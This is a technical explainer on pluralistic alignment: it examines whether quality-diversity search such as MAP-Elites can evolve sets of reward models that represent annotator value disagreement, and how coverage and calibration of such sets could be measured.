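# Quality-diversity search for reward models that cover human value disagreement

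## Reward models, annotator disagreement and quality-diversity search

A reward model scores responses to a prompt. Developers train it to predict which responses people prefer, then use its scores to train chatbots. People often disagree about which response is better, and a single score can't represent that disagreement. Quality-diversity search is a family of evolutionary algorithms that keep many good solutions that differ from one another, while most optimisers look for one best solution. It might produce a set of reward models, or of language models trained on rewards, in which people with conflicting values can each find one that matches their judgments.

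### From comparisons to a reward model

Reward models are part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its usual three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example responses. Next they show annotators, the people who judge responses, two responses to the same prompt and ask them to pick the better one. They fit a reward model to these choices. Finally they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Comparisons are attractive because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

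A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices. If r(y) is the score of response y, then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

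The language model that learns from these scores is called the policy. Training maximises its average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Without the penalty, training can push the policy towards responses that score highly because of mistakes in the reward model.

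### What one score does with a 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer a full explanation and 30% always prefer a short answer. A developer pools their comparisons and fits one reward model. The best fit solves σ(d) = 0.7, where d is the full explanation's reward minus the short answer's, so d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

The reward model correctly predicts how likely a randomly chosen annotator is to pick each response, but when it is used to judge which response is better, it always ranks the majority's choice higher. A larger network or more data would not help, because the model gives each response a single score and can therefore rank two responses in only one order, while the two groups need opposite orders. The exception is when the prompt reveals who is asking, because the model can then score the same response differently for different people.

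*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version of this result. It shows that pooled training settles on the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. It also proves a minimum distance between the pooled reward and the reward that would suit a given group. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the feedback shrinks.

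Policy training can then turn a 70% majority into near-unanimity. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the policy multiplies its initial odds of one response over another by e^(d/τ). With τ = 1, a policy that started out indifferent would give the long answer 70% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 4,800, and the policy almost never gives the short answer. Chakraborty and colleagues saw this kind of loss in an experiment on film reviews, where a majority group cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. The policy they trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity completely.

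Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can represent annotator disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A gap of 0.85 might therefore mean that the population is split into two firm camps or that everyone mildly prefers the long answer. In practice, the gap may barely shrink. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to predict helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale. With majority labels, the favoured response led by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 1.34 points where they were sharply divided.

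### Which disagreements are about values

A 70/30 split can also arise without a conflict of values. Perhaps every annotator would prefer the long answer on reflection, but many were hurrying. Statisticians model this with a reliability parameter β, which Liu and colleagues include in the formula P = σ(β(r(y1) − r(y2))). If the long answer's true score is three points higher and β is 0.28, the formula gives the same 70% as the two firm camps above. Hurried annotators don't need their own reward model, because they share everyone else's scores but follow them less closely.

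Annotators may also disagree because the prompt is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database. One response describes itself as a server, and the other displays a command prompt and waits. Annotators who choose differently here may have the same values but have read the request differently, so a clarifying question would serve them better than a second reward model.

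Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% and 24% of the response pairs in two public datasets. They sorted samples of these by hand, allowing several causes for one disagreement. Response length played a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other, underspecified prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. Disagreement over whether to comply or refuse appeared in only 5% and 4%. A search over data like these would have far more examples of disagreement about length than about morals, and it could return a varied set of reward models that barely reflects the value conflicts that motivated the search.

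Some recorded choices may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, separate genuine preferences from answers given by people with no opinion, preferences made up on the spot, and artefacts of how the question was asked. They propose checking for these by asking the same question again later, rewording it, and changing the order of the options. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. These checks don't catch annotators who interpret a question differently from each other but consistently. For example, one annotator may always read "helpful" as informative while another always reads it as emotionally supportive.

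*Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which is noise. If the annotators in the running example were asked again, two camps would split along the same lines, while hurried annotators would split differently. If ambiguity caused the split, adding the missing detail to the prompt should shrink it.

All of these checks require a record of who chose what, but many preference datasets publish only totals. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that without annotator identities, infinitely many different mixes of people fit the same vote shares. Suppose half the annotators prefer the long answer on one prompt and half prefer the blunt answer on another. The totals are the same whether the same people prefer both or nobody does. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*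 (2026) cites a related theorem that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. Many choices by the same identified person can supply similar information, because they show which preferences go together.

### How quality-diversity search works

Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, define the aim of quality-diversity search as finding a large collection of solutions that covers a "descriptor space" and is as diverse and high-performing as possible. A descriptor is a set of measured features that records a solution's type. Cully and Demiris judge a collection by how much of the space it covers, how evenly it does so, and how good the solution of each type is.

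The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, illustrate with robot design. The user picks a quality score, say speed, and a few descriptors, say height and weight. Dividing each descriptor into ranges gives a grid of cells, or niches. The algorithm then looks for the fastest tall and heavy robot, the fastest tall and light one, and so on through the grid. The stored solutions form the archive, with at most one per cell. The procedure runs as follows:

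1. Generate some random solutions, measure the descriptor and quality score of each, and place it in its cell. If several land in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick one of the stored solutions at random as a parent.
3. Make a varied copy, by changing the parent at random or by combining it with another stored solution.
4. Measure the copy's descriptor and quality score.
5. If the copy's cell is empty, store it there. If the cell has an occupant, replace it only if the copy scores higher. Then return to step 2, until time or money runs out.

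A copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, so a good solution of one type can become the starting point for another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for the individual cells than separate searches did. Cully and Demiris report that an earlier algorithm of the same family built a collection of robot behaviours at least five times faster than optimising each behaviour on its own. These results are the best reason to consider evolution here, since a developer who knows the annotator groups could just train one reward model for each. However, results from robots do not establish whether reward models for common views make good starting points for rare ones.

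Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, write the objective as a sum over cells:

QD score = Σ_c max { f(θ) : desc(θ) ∈ c }

Here θ is a solution, f(θ) its quality score and desc(θ) its descriptor. Each cell c contributes the quality of its best solution, and an empty cell contributes nothing.

An invented example with four cells shows the arithmetic. The solutions are reward models, and the numbers are quality scores between 0 and 1. One descriptor records whether a model favours short or long responses, and the other records whether it favours refusing or answering borderline requests.

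| | Favours refusing | Favours answering |
|---|---|---|
| Favours short responses | 0.70 | empty |
| Favours long responses | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The QD score is 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 2.10. The algorithm makes a varied copy of the model that scores 0.80. The copy favours short responses and answering, and has a quality of 0.55. It goes into the empty cell, which raises the total to 2.65. A second copy favours long responses and refusing, and scores 0.66. It replaces the model that scored 0.60 in that cell, which brings the total to 2.71. A third copy scores 0.78 but lands in the same cell as the model that scores 0.80, so the algorithm discards it, even though it scores higher than the models in the other three cells.

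The search can therefore keep a weak model that is alone in its cell and discard a strong one because a slightly stronger model falls in the same cell. Filling the empty cell also raised the total far more than improving an occupied one, and the formula doesn't account for whether anyone holds the combination of views in that cell.

Mouret and Clune note that a cell in the archive may stay empty because no possible solution has that combination of features, or because one exists but the search never reached it. The grid also grows quickly with the number of descriptors. With ten ranges per descriptor, two descriptors make 100 cells and six make a million.

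### LoRA adapters

According to Cully and Demiris, MAP-Elites repeats its loop several million times. That is feasible for simulated robots, but not for language models with billions of weights if each copy is a complete new model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters reduce the number of weights that change between copies. The developer freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA and only B and A change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million.

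The archive can then hold many small adapters for one shared model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an evolutionary search that selected for diversity and ended with an archive of 28 adapters. Adapters reduce storage and training, but evaluating each candidate still requires running the whole language model, so an evolutionary search over adapters must use far fewer trials than a search over simulated robots.

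### Three tests

To do what its advocates would want, the search must produce, for every annotator group, a reward model that judges as that group does. An annotator group is a set of people whose choices follow a shared pattern, whether or not anyone has labelled them as a group. Developers must test for such matches on comparisons they kept out of training and selection, and they can measure coverage from the results in several ways. This test comes first because no later step can repair a failure. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, observe that reweighting a system's components cannot recover a perspective that none of them represents.

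The search also has to keep specialists, which are members that serve one group very well and others poorly. MAP-Elites compares members only within a cell, so a specialist can still lose its place to another member in the same cell. If the descriptor fails to separate a minority's reward model from the majority's, and the quality score is agreement with all annotators pooled, MAP-Elites will keep the majority's model and discard the minority's, and the 70/30 problem will recur inside the archive.

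The last test is whether the models in filled niches match real people, since an archive can be full of models that differ from one another and match nobody. Wu and Bodhwani warn that even a component that predicts comparisons well need not correspond to a stable value, a community or a social group. They suggest checking whether the component reappears in resampled data and generalises to new questions, and asking people to confirm any label researchers give it.

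Nobody appears to have published an experiment that evolves a population of reward models by quality-diversity search and tests its members against identified annotators. The closest work differs in at least one respect. *EvoPref* (2026) evolves language models with LoRA adapters, which are policies, not reward models. *Habitats* (2026) evolves rewards, but these are program code that sets goals for artificial agents and are not based on human comparisons. Halpern and colleagues learn a set of reward functions from human disagreement, but without evolution, and they aim to match the share of people on each side of a comparison, not to recover the groups. The earlier *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) used people's similarity judgments to learn the descriptor for a quality-diversity search, and listed differences in people's preferences among the problems it left for future work.

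## How to measure whether a population covers the disagreement

An experiment that did both would need a measure of how well its reward models cover the annotators. The right measure depends on whether the annotators fall into a few camps or spread along a continuum, and on how much of their disagreement would remain if they were asked again.

### What disagreement looks like in the data

MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of the disagreements in each dataset by cause. Besides length, formatting played a part in 20% of the sampled MultiPref disagreements and 32% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%. Differing views of what is safe played a part in 16% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2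 sample. A population of reward models could therefore score well on HelpSteer2 while representing almost no disagreement about safety. Many disagreements are also mild. Annotators on both sides felt strongly in only 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined how ratings were distributed in the same datasets. HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. For 43% of responses, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. For 28%, the ratings formed clusters with a gap between them, and 24% received both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on 46% of pairs, though they agreed completely about harmlessness on 87%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of human preferences often has several peaks, so they built a reward model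 that outputs a distribution of scores.

Three to five ratings are too few to establish that. If every annotator prefers the same response but, through haste, picks it only 85% of the time, four annotators will still disagree on 48% of pairs (1 − 0.85⁴ − 0.15⁴), even though there are no camps. The agreement about harmlessness suggests that carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, although many of those pairs may have contained nothing harmful. Researchers have to follow the same person across many comparisons to tell camps from noise.

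In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and showed each of them 20 everyday prompts. Most prompts came with one response that leaned towards secular or self-expression values, one that leaned towards traditional or survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security), and one in between. The researchers averaged each person's choices to get a score on each of these two dimensions. The scores spread widely within every country but had a single peak near the middle. That looks more like a continuum than two camps, although each score averages only a handful of choices, and noise in those choices could blur two camps into one. A continuum has no natural number of annotator groups, so a population of reward models covers it by having a member close enough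 to each person.

The same study found that ordinary preference data can hide these differences. When 21 language models answered the prompts in English, their answers matched the values of only 41% of people. In 60% to 80% of cases, four responses sampled from a model included no traditional response, or no survival response. If both candidates in a comparison express the same values, two people with opposite values have no reason to choose differently, and one reward model can predict both their choices. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the share of prompts with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%, and with at least one survival response from 30% to 53%. Any test of coverage needs comparisons on which people with different values would choose differently.

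Forced choices can also exaggerate disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three responses to a prompt separately. Three participants judged each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. This is about what chance would produce, since participants accepted 65% of all responses and random acceptance at that rate would give about 80%. Still, a forced choice would have recorded disagreement between people who were content with either response. A reward model that ranks two acceptable responses in the wrong order does those people little harm.

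### How much of the disagreement belongs to the person

To follow individuals, a dataset must record who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, had them talk with 21 language models, and linked every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a profile. Preferences differed even among people who asked the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants whose prompts amounted to "Does God exist?". No language model suited most people. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among four.

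PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same responses. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released with their survey, includes more than 2,500 prompts that at least ten people judged, so researchers can use it to estimate vote shares. Its 233,319 comparisons also include many conversations per annotator, which lets researchers follow individuals.

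People are not very consistent when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Suppose each choice independently matches the person's settled preference with probability q. Ignoring ties, two choices then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.68 when q = 0.8. Even a reward model that captured these people's settled preferences perfectly would then predict at most about 80% of their choices.

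Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same PRISM participant. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

General preferences seem steadier than individual choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But when the same people both scored and ranked four conversations in one sitting, their highest-scored conversation was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time.

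*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM and found stable differences in how much weight people give to several features of a response, above all its length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate these weights well. Personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a stronger model of the pooled data improved them by 1.11. Kirk, Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when people judged new responses. Participants chose the language model tuned to them personally in 31.8% of trials and the one tuned on pooled preferences in 28.5%, where chance was 25%.

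These results are discouraging for any method that gives different people different reward models, including evolutionary search. But PRISM probably understates what such methods could gain, because its candidate responses came from language models with similar values. Using PRISM's prompts, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that standard training methods struggled to learn any of the four value orientations from the original responses, but did much better when the responses were deliberately varied.

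Tracking demographic groups is a poor substitute for tracking individuals. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) measured how strongly annotators' demographics and politics were associated with their labels for election-related posts, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The reported values ranged from 0.07 to 0.27, and the highest was between political ideology and the label "speculation". *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, income, politics and similar attributes explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

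How well demographics predict people's ratings depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found a strong demographic signal in ratings of toxicity and politeness but a weak one in a dataset about the safety of chatbot responses. The survey *Beyond Consensus* warns against inferring an individual's judgments from group membership, but also cites evidence of stable individual tendencies. Grouping people by their values works better. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes each rater's values in a short text inferred from their ratings. These texts held more usable information about raters than demographics did, and clusters based on them explained more of the variation in ratings than the most predictive demographic groups. A population with one reward model per demographic group could therefore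 miss much of the disagreement.

### Cell coverage and union coverage

Researchers could score a population of reward models in at least four ways, which need different data:

| Measure | What it counts | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cell coverage | Niches that hold a reward model | Descriptors only |
| Union coverage | Comparisons that at least one reward model gets right | Choices |
| Annotator coverage | People whose held-out choices one reward model predicts well | Choices linked to people |
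| Pairwise calibration | How closely the reward models' vote shares match people's | Vote shares |

Cell coverage is the number of filled cells divided by the total number of cells. The four-cell archive in the previous section reached 100% without any input from annotators. Even 100 random reward models, each equally likely to land in any of 100 cells, would fill about 63 of them. Coverage also depends on the grid, since merging neighbouring cells can raise it without changing any reward model. Cell coverage is useful for checking whether a search is exploring, but it doesn't measure whether the reward models found match anyone's values.

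Union coverage does use human choices. It is the share of comparisons for which some member of the population prefers the response that the annotator chose. On two-way choices this is far too easy. A model that flips a coin is wrong half the time, so K independent coin-flippers are all wrong with probability 2^−K, and their union coverage is

1 − 2^−K.

If a comparison counts as covered when at least one model ranks it correctly, three models that guess at random cover 87.5% of comparisons on average, and seven cover 99.2%. Two models get a perfect score if the second reverses every ranking of the first, because on each comparison one of the two is right. This affects how to interpret coverage figures such as *EvoPref*'s.

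Union coverage makes more sense for problems with many possible answers and a reliable way to recognise the right one. If a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of solving a programming problem, seven guesses solve it only about 0.7% of the time. With preferences, nobody can tell which member to trust on a new comparison unless the same member has been right for that person before.

### Annotator coverage

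Annotator coverage adds that requirement, which makes it the closest of the four to the question of whether each person can find a reward model that judges as they do. For each annotator i, a researcher sets some comparisons aside for testing and uses the rest to pick the member m_i that best predicts i's choices. With N annotators and an accuracy threshold t,

annotator coverage = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ A_i(m_i) ≥ t ].

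Here A_i(m_i) is the chosen member's accuracy on i's test comparisons, which were held out from training and selection. The indicator 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Without the separate test set, a large archive looks good by luck. If 100 reward models choose at random on the same 20 comparisons from one person, a typical model gets 10 right, but the luckiest gets about 15 or 16. If a person counts as covered when at least one model gets 75% right, this archive would appear to cover 88% of annotators, but the models chosen for them would be right only half the time on fresh comparisons. A bigger archive makes this worse because each person has more chances of a lucky match.

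The test set also has to be reasonably large. A reward model with a true accuracy of 80%, roughly the ceiling implied by the three-day repeat test, scores below 75% about one time in five on 20 test comparisons, but only about 9% of the time on 100. A PRISM participant with six conversations can't supply close to 100 independent test comparisons after researchers have used some to choose the member. Researchers could pool many participants' results to estimate average accuracy, but they couldn't say with confidence which individuals the archive covers.

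A high score can also hide a failure to cover disagreement. Suppose a minority annotator agrees with the majority on 80% of comparisons. The majority's reward model predicts 80% of this person's choices and clears the 75% threshold, but it is wrong on every comparison where the person's distinctive values matter. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on contested comparisons separately, and compare it with the accuracy of a single model trained on everyone. The small gains that Chen and colleagues found show that such a model can be hard to beat. An overall average can hide a similar failure, because coverage can be 95% even when every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population is missed.

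### Pairwise calibration

Halpern and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need to know who made each choice. Each reward model r_j gets a weight α_j, with the weights adding up to 1, and casts a weighted vote on every pair of responses. The share of the vote for response y1 over y2 is

p̂ = Σ_j α_j · 1[ r_j(y1) > r_j(y2) ].

If p* is the share of people who prefer y1, the calibration error is the average squared difference over prompts and pairs of responses:

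error = E[ (p̂ − p*)² ].

A population is perfectly pairwise calibrated when the error is zero. In the running example, 70% of people prefer the long answer. A single reward model that ranks the long answer first gives it 100% of the vote, so the error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Adding a second model with the opposite ranking, and weighting the first 0.7 and the second 0.3, brings the error to zero.

Halpern and colleagues compare their trained populations with the best possible single reward model, which always picks the majority's choice. This is a weak baseline when opinion is nearly even. K equally weighted models that each choose by a fair coin flip have an expected squared error of (p* − 0.5)² + 1/(4K), where p* is the share of people who prefer a given option. With K = 7 and a 70/30 split, this is about 0.076, which is lower than the single model's 0.09.

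More generally, if m is the average share of people on the majority side, K coin-flippers beat the best single model whenever 1/(4K) is less than 0.75 − m. Halpern and colleagues report an average of 63% for MultiPref, so three coin-flippers would be enough there. For a dataset of Reddit summaries the average is 84%, so no number of coin-flippers would beat the best single model. Beating a single model on MultiPref is therefore weak evidence that a population has learned anyone's preferences. A fairer test would use either coin-flippers or a forecast of 50% for every pair as an additional baseline.

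Vote shares from a few annotators are also noisy. Halpern and colleagues prove that measuring them with n people per pair adds the same amount to the expected error of every population, equal to the average of p*(1 − p*)/n. For a 70/30 split and four annotators this is 0.21/4, or about 0.05, so even a perfect population would appear to be off by that much. Because this amount is constant, researchers can still compare populations on the same data, but they can't read the measured error as the true distance from perfect calibration.

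### Why vote shares cannot reveal the groups

Pairwise calibration can be perfect even when none of the reward models matches any person's preferences. Take the earlier archive's two descriptors, response length and whether the response refuses or answers a borderline request. Suppose the two responses differ only in length in half the test comparisons, and only in whether they refuse in the other half. A search returns two equally weighted reward models, one favouring long responses and answering, and the other favouring short responses and refusing.

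Here are two populations that might have supplied the votes:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Half the people want | Long responses, answering | Long responses, refusing |
| The other half want | Short responses, refusing | Short responses, answering |
| Share preferring long responses | 50% | 50% |
| Share preferring answering | 50% | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator coverage (threshold 75%) | 100% | 0% |

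Each person in population A has a reward model that agrees with them on every comparison, while each reward model in population B agrees with each person on exactly half, which is no better than chance. The two populations have identical vote shares, so more votes on these comparisons would not distinguish them. Both have 100% union coverage, because the two reward models in each population always disagree, and both have 50% cell coverage.

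A search guided only by vote shares would not favor the reward models that population B needs. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit, and they do not report accuracy because they think it means little when nobody knows which annotator made which choice.

Vote shares can also hide how strongly people feel. Fang and colleagues study reward models that give each response an average score and a spread around it. They prove that multiplying every average and every spread by the same number leaves the predicted vote shares unchanged. They set the scale by adding labels for whether each response clears a low and a high bar for quality. Those labels wouldn't show which preferences the same person holds together.

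Annotator identities would distinguish population A from population B. If the dataset records each person's choices on both kinds of comparison, a researcher can count how many people prefer both long responses and answering. Half the people in population A do, and nobody in population B does.

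## Choosing what separates the niches and what counts as quality

Researchers can use annotator identities to check an archive after the search, but during the search the descriptor determines which reward models the algorithm keeps. If two models fall in the same cell, the algorithm deletes one of them, no matter how much they differ on questions that the descriptor doesn't measure. The designer therefore has to choose which differences put models in separate cells and which score determines the model each cell keeps.

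A reward model's descriptor has to come from the scores it gives, because it has no physical traits like a robot's height or weight. For example, to measure how far a reward model favours tradition, a researcher could write 100 pairs of responses in which one defers to tradition and the other doesn't, and record how often the model scores the traditional one higher. If that rate is near 50%, the sampling error with 100 pairs is about five percentage points. On an axis divided into ten cells, that is half the width of a cell, so some models will land in a neighbouring cell by chance.

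The axes could come from at least six sources:

| Source of the axes | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Values chosen by hand | A list of values, with test pairs for each | Any value not on the list |
| Scores on several objectives | A way to score each objective | Disagreement about what an objective means |
| Agreement with known groups | Comparisons linked to groups or people | Unlabelled groups and splits within a group |
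| Patterns found without labels | Many reward models to compare | Small differences that matter to people |
| Human similarity judgments | Hundreds or thousands of judgments | Differences that most judges overlook |
| Language model labels | A prompt and a capable model | Distinctions that the labelling model doesn't draw |

### Axes set in advance

Hand-chosen axes are the easiest to interpret. The two dimensions from the five-country survey, secular versus traditional values and self-expression versus survival values, are natural candidates. But two reward models that match on both dimensions would share a cell even if they disagreed completely about animal welfare. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) criticizes MAP-Elites more generally for depending on predefined descriptors even when nobody knows which ones would be best.

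Another option is to separate niches by scores on objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as *EvoPref* does. This mixes up a model's type with its quality. A reward model that scores badly on both objectives gets its own cell, even though it doesn't represent a distinct point of view. Two people may also agree that answers should be helpful but disagree about what helps, and a single helpfulness score can't separate them.

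If researchers know the annotator groups, each axis can measure how well a model agrees with one group. Fang and colleagues note that existing methods for learning group-specific or personal rewards rely on information such as demographics, group membership or user data. Much of a grid with these axes may be unreachable. On comparisons where two groups always take opposite sides, a model that agrees with one group 80% of the time agrees with the other 20%. If each axis is divided into ten ranges, only ten of the 100 cells can hold a model.

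*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) requires a record of who made each comparison, but not which group they belong to. It fits a small number K of basic reward functions to everyone's comparisons, and gives each annotator a set of weights that add up to 1. An annotator's personal reward is the weighted sum of the basic functions. If one basic function favours tradition and another favours self-expression, a person might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The paper uses these personal rewards to represent potential members of a jury. A quality-diversity search could use the weights as its axes, and place each reward model by fitting weights to its rankings as if it were another annotator. These axes would reflect how people's choices differ, but fitting them takes more comparisons per person than PRISM has for most participants.

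### Axes found without labels

AURORA, a method from robotics, trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. Those numbers become the axes. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objects that such axes often capture whatever varies most among the current solutions, which may not be the variation the search needs. Reward models could easily vary most in how much they favour long responses, since length is a common source of disagreement.

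*AutoQD* (2025) also finds descriptors automatically, but it checks the results against behaviour spaces that experts defined. Experts can supply such a reference for a walking robot, but there is no agreed reference for human values, which is the reason to learn the axes.

### Learning the axes from similarity judgments

Ding and colleagues' method, QDHF, asks people which of two solutions is more like a third. Nobody has to name the axes. The method extracts features from each solution x and projects them onto a few numbers, z, which serve as its descriptor. If a judge says that x1 is more like x2 than x3, training reduces the triplet loss

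max(0, m + D(z1, z2) − D(z1, z3)),

where D is distance and m is a margin. Suppose m is 1, x2 is 2 units from x1, and x3 is 2.5 units away. The loss is 0.5, so training pulls x2 closer or pushes x3 further off. Once x3 is at least one unit further away than x2, the loss is zero and the judgment has no more effect.

Early solutions are mostly poor, and axes learned from them may not suit the better ones that appear later. QDHF therefore trains the projection four times, at the start and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the search, using a quarter of its judgments each time. After each update, it re-sorts the current solutions into cells using the new axes.

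The researchers tested QDHF on a simulated robot arm with ten joints and on a robot moving through a maze. No people took part in these two tests. A program answered the similarity questions by comparing where the arm or the robot ended up, giving 1,000 judgments for the arm and 200 for the maze. Because the true descriptor was known, the researchers could re-sort QDHF's solutions into a grid based on it and calculate QD scores, normalised to 100 for the arm:

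| Method | Arm, everything found | Arm, final archive | Maze, everything found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True descriptor | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| QDHF with all judgments collected at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Best AURORA result | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

QDHF nearly matched a search that knew the true descriptor when all the solutions it generated were counted. Its final archive was much worse, and in the maze it was no better than the alternatives. QDHF had found varied solutions but discarded many of them because its learned axes put them in the same cell. With reward models, the discarded solutions could include the only one that suited some minority. LoRA adapters are small, so a developer could guard against this by saving every candidate and testing them all against annotators later.

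For images, QDHF searched for varied outputs from the image generator Stable Diffusion. CLIP, a model that links images and text, scored quality by how well each image matched the prompt. The comparison method generated images at random and kept those with the highest CLIP scores. Human raters preferred QDHF's set 58.4% of the time and the random set 31.9% of the time, and 66.7% found QDHF's set more diverse. But for the prompt of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, more than half preferred the random set, even though most found QDHF's images more diverse.

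QDHF's images were also further apart on average, at 0.517 against 0.405. This is weaker evidence than the raters' verdicts because DreamSim, a model that predicts human similarity judgments, both supplied the 10,000 judgments that guided the search and measured the distances.

*Diversity from Human Feedback*, or DivHF, appeared within days of QDHF's first version in October 2023. It shows a judge three solutions and asks which two are most alike and which two are most different. It then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to similarities instead of rewards. If s12 is the similarity of the most alike pair and s13 that of the most different pair, the model should give a high value to

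σ(λ(s12 − s13)),

where λ controls how sharply it separates them.

DivHF's researchers claim that it performs better than QDHF. On four simulated walking robots, with a program again acting as the judge, DivHF identified both pairs correctly in 31% to 72% of cases, compared with 31% to 61% for QDHF's loss and 17% for guessing. DivHF had a higher QD score than QDHF's loss on three of the four robots and a lower one on the fourth. A search with the true descriptor scored about two and a half times as high as DivHF on average. The comparison used QDHF's loss in DivHF's set-up, which collected all 25,000 judgments in advance. It therefore tested the two loss functions without the repeated retraining that had raised QDHF's score on the arm from 54.5 to 72.5.

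### Whose idea of similarity

Both methods learn one set of axes, as if everyone agreed on which things are similar. The image experiment also relied on DreamSim, whose training data excluded disagreement. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) wanted judgments that all observers share, so they started with 100,000 sets of three images and dropped any on which judges disagreed. This left 20,019 sets, each with at least six unanimous votes. That filtering makes sense for a general measure of visual similarity, but it removes the examples most useful to a search meant to represent disagreement.

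People disagree about how similar things are, and their disagreements are stable. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants gave the same answer 88% of the time when a question was repeated. After allowing for this inconsistency, the researchers estimated that their samples held 5 to 13 different concepts of each animal and 9 to 19 of each politician. Two random people had a 13% to 33% chance of sharing a concept of a politician. Participants typically expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did. A research team could easily make the same mistake and assume that everyone shares its sense of similarity.

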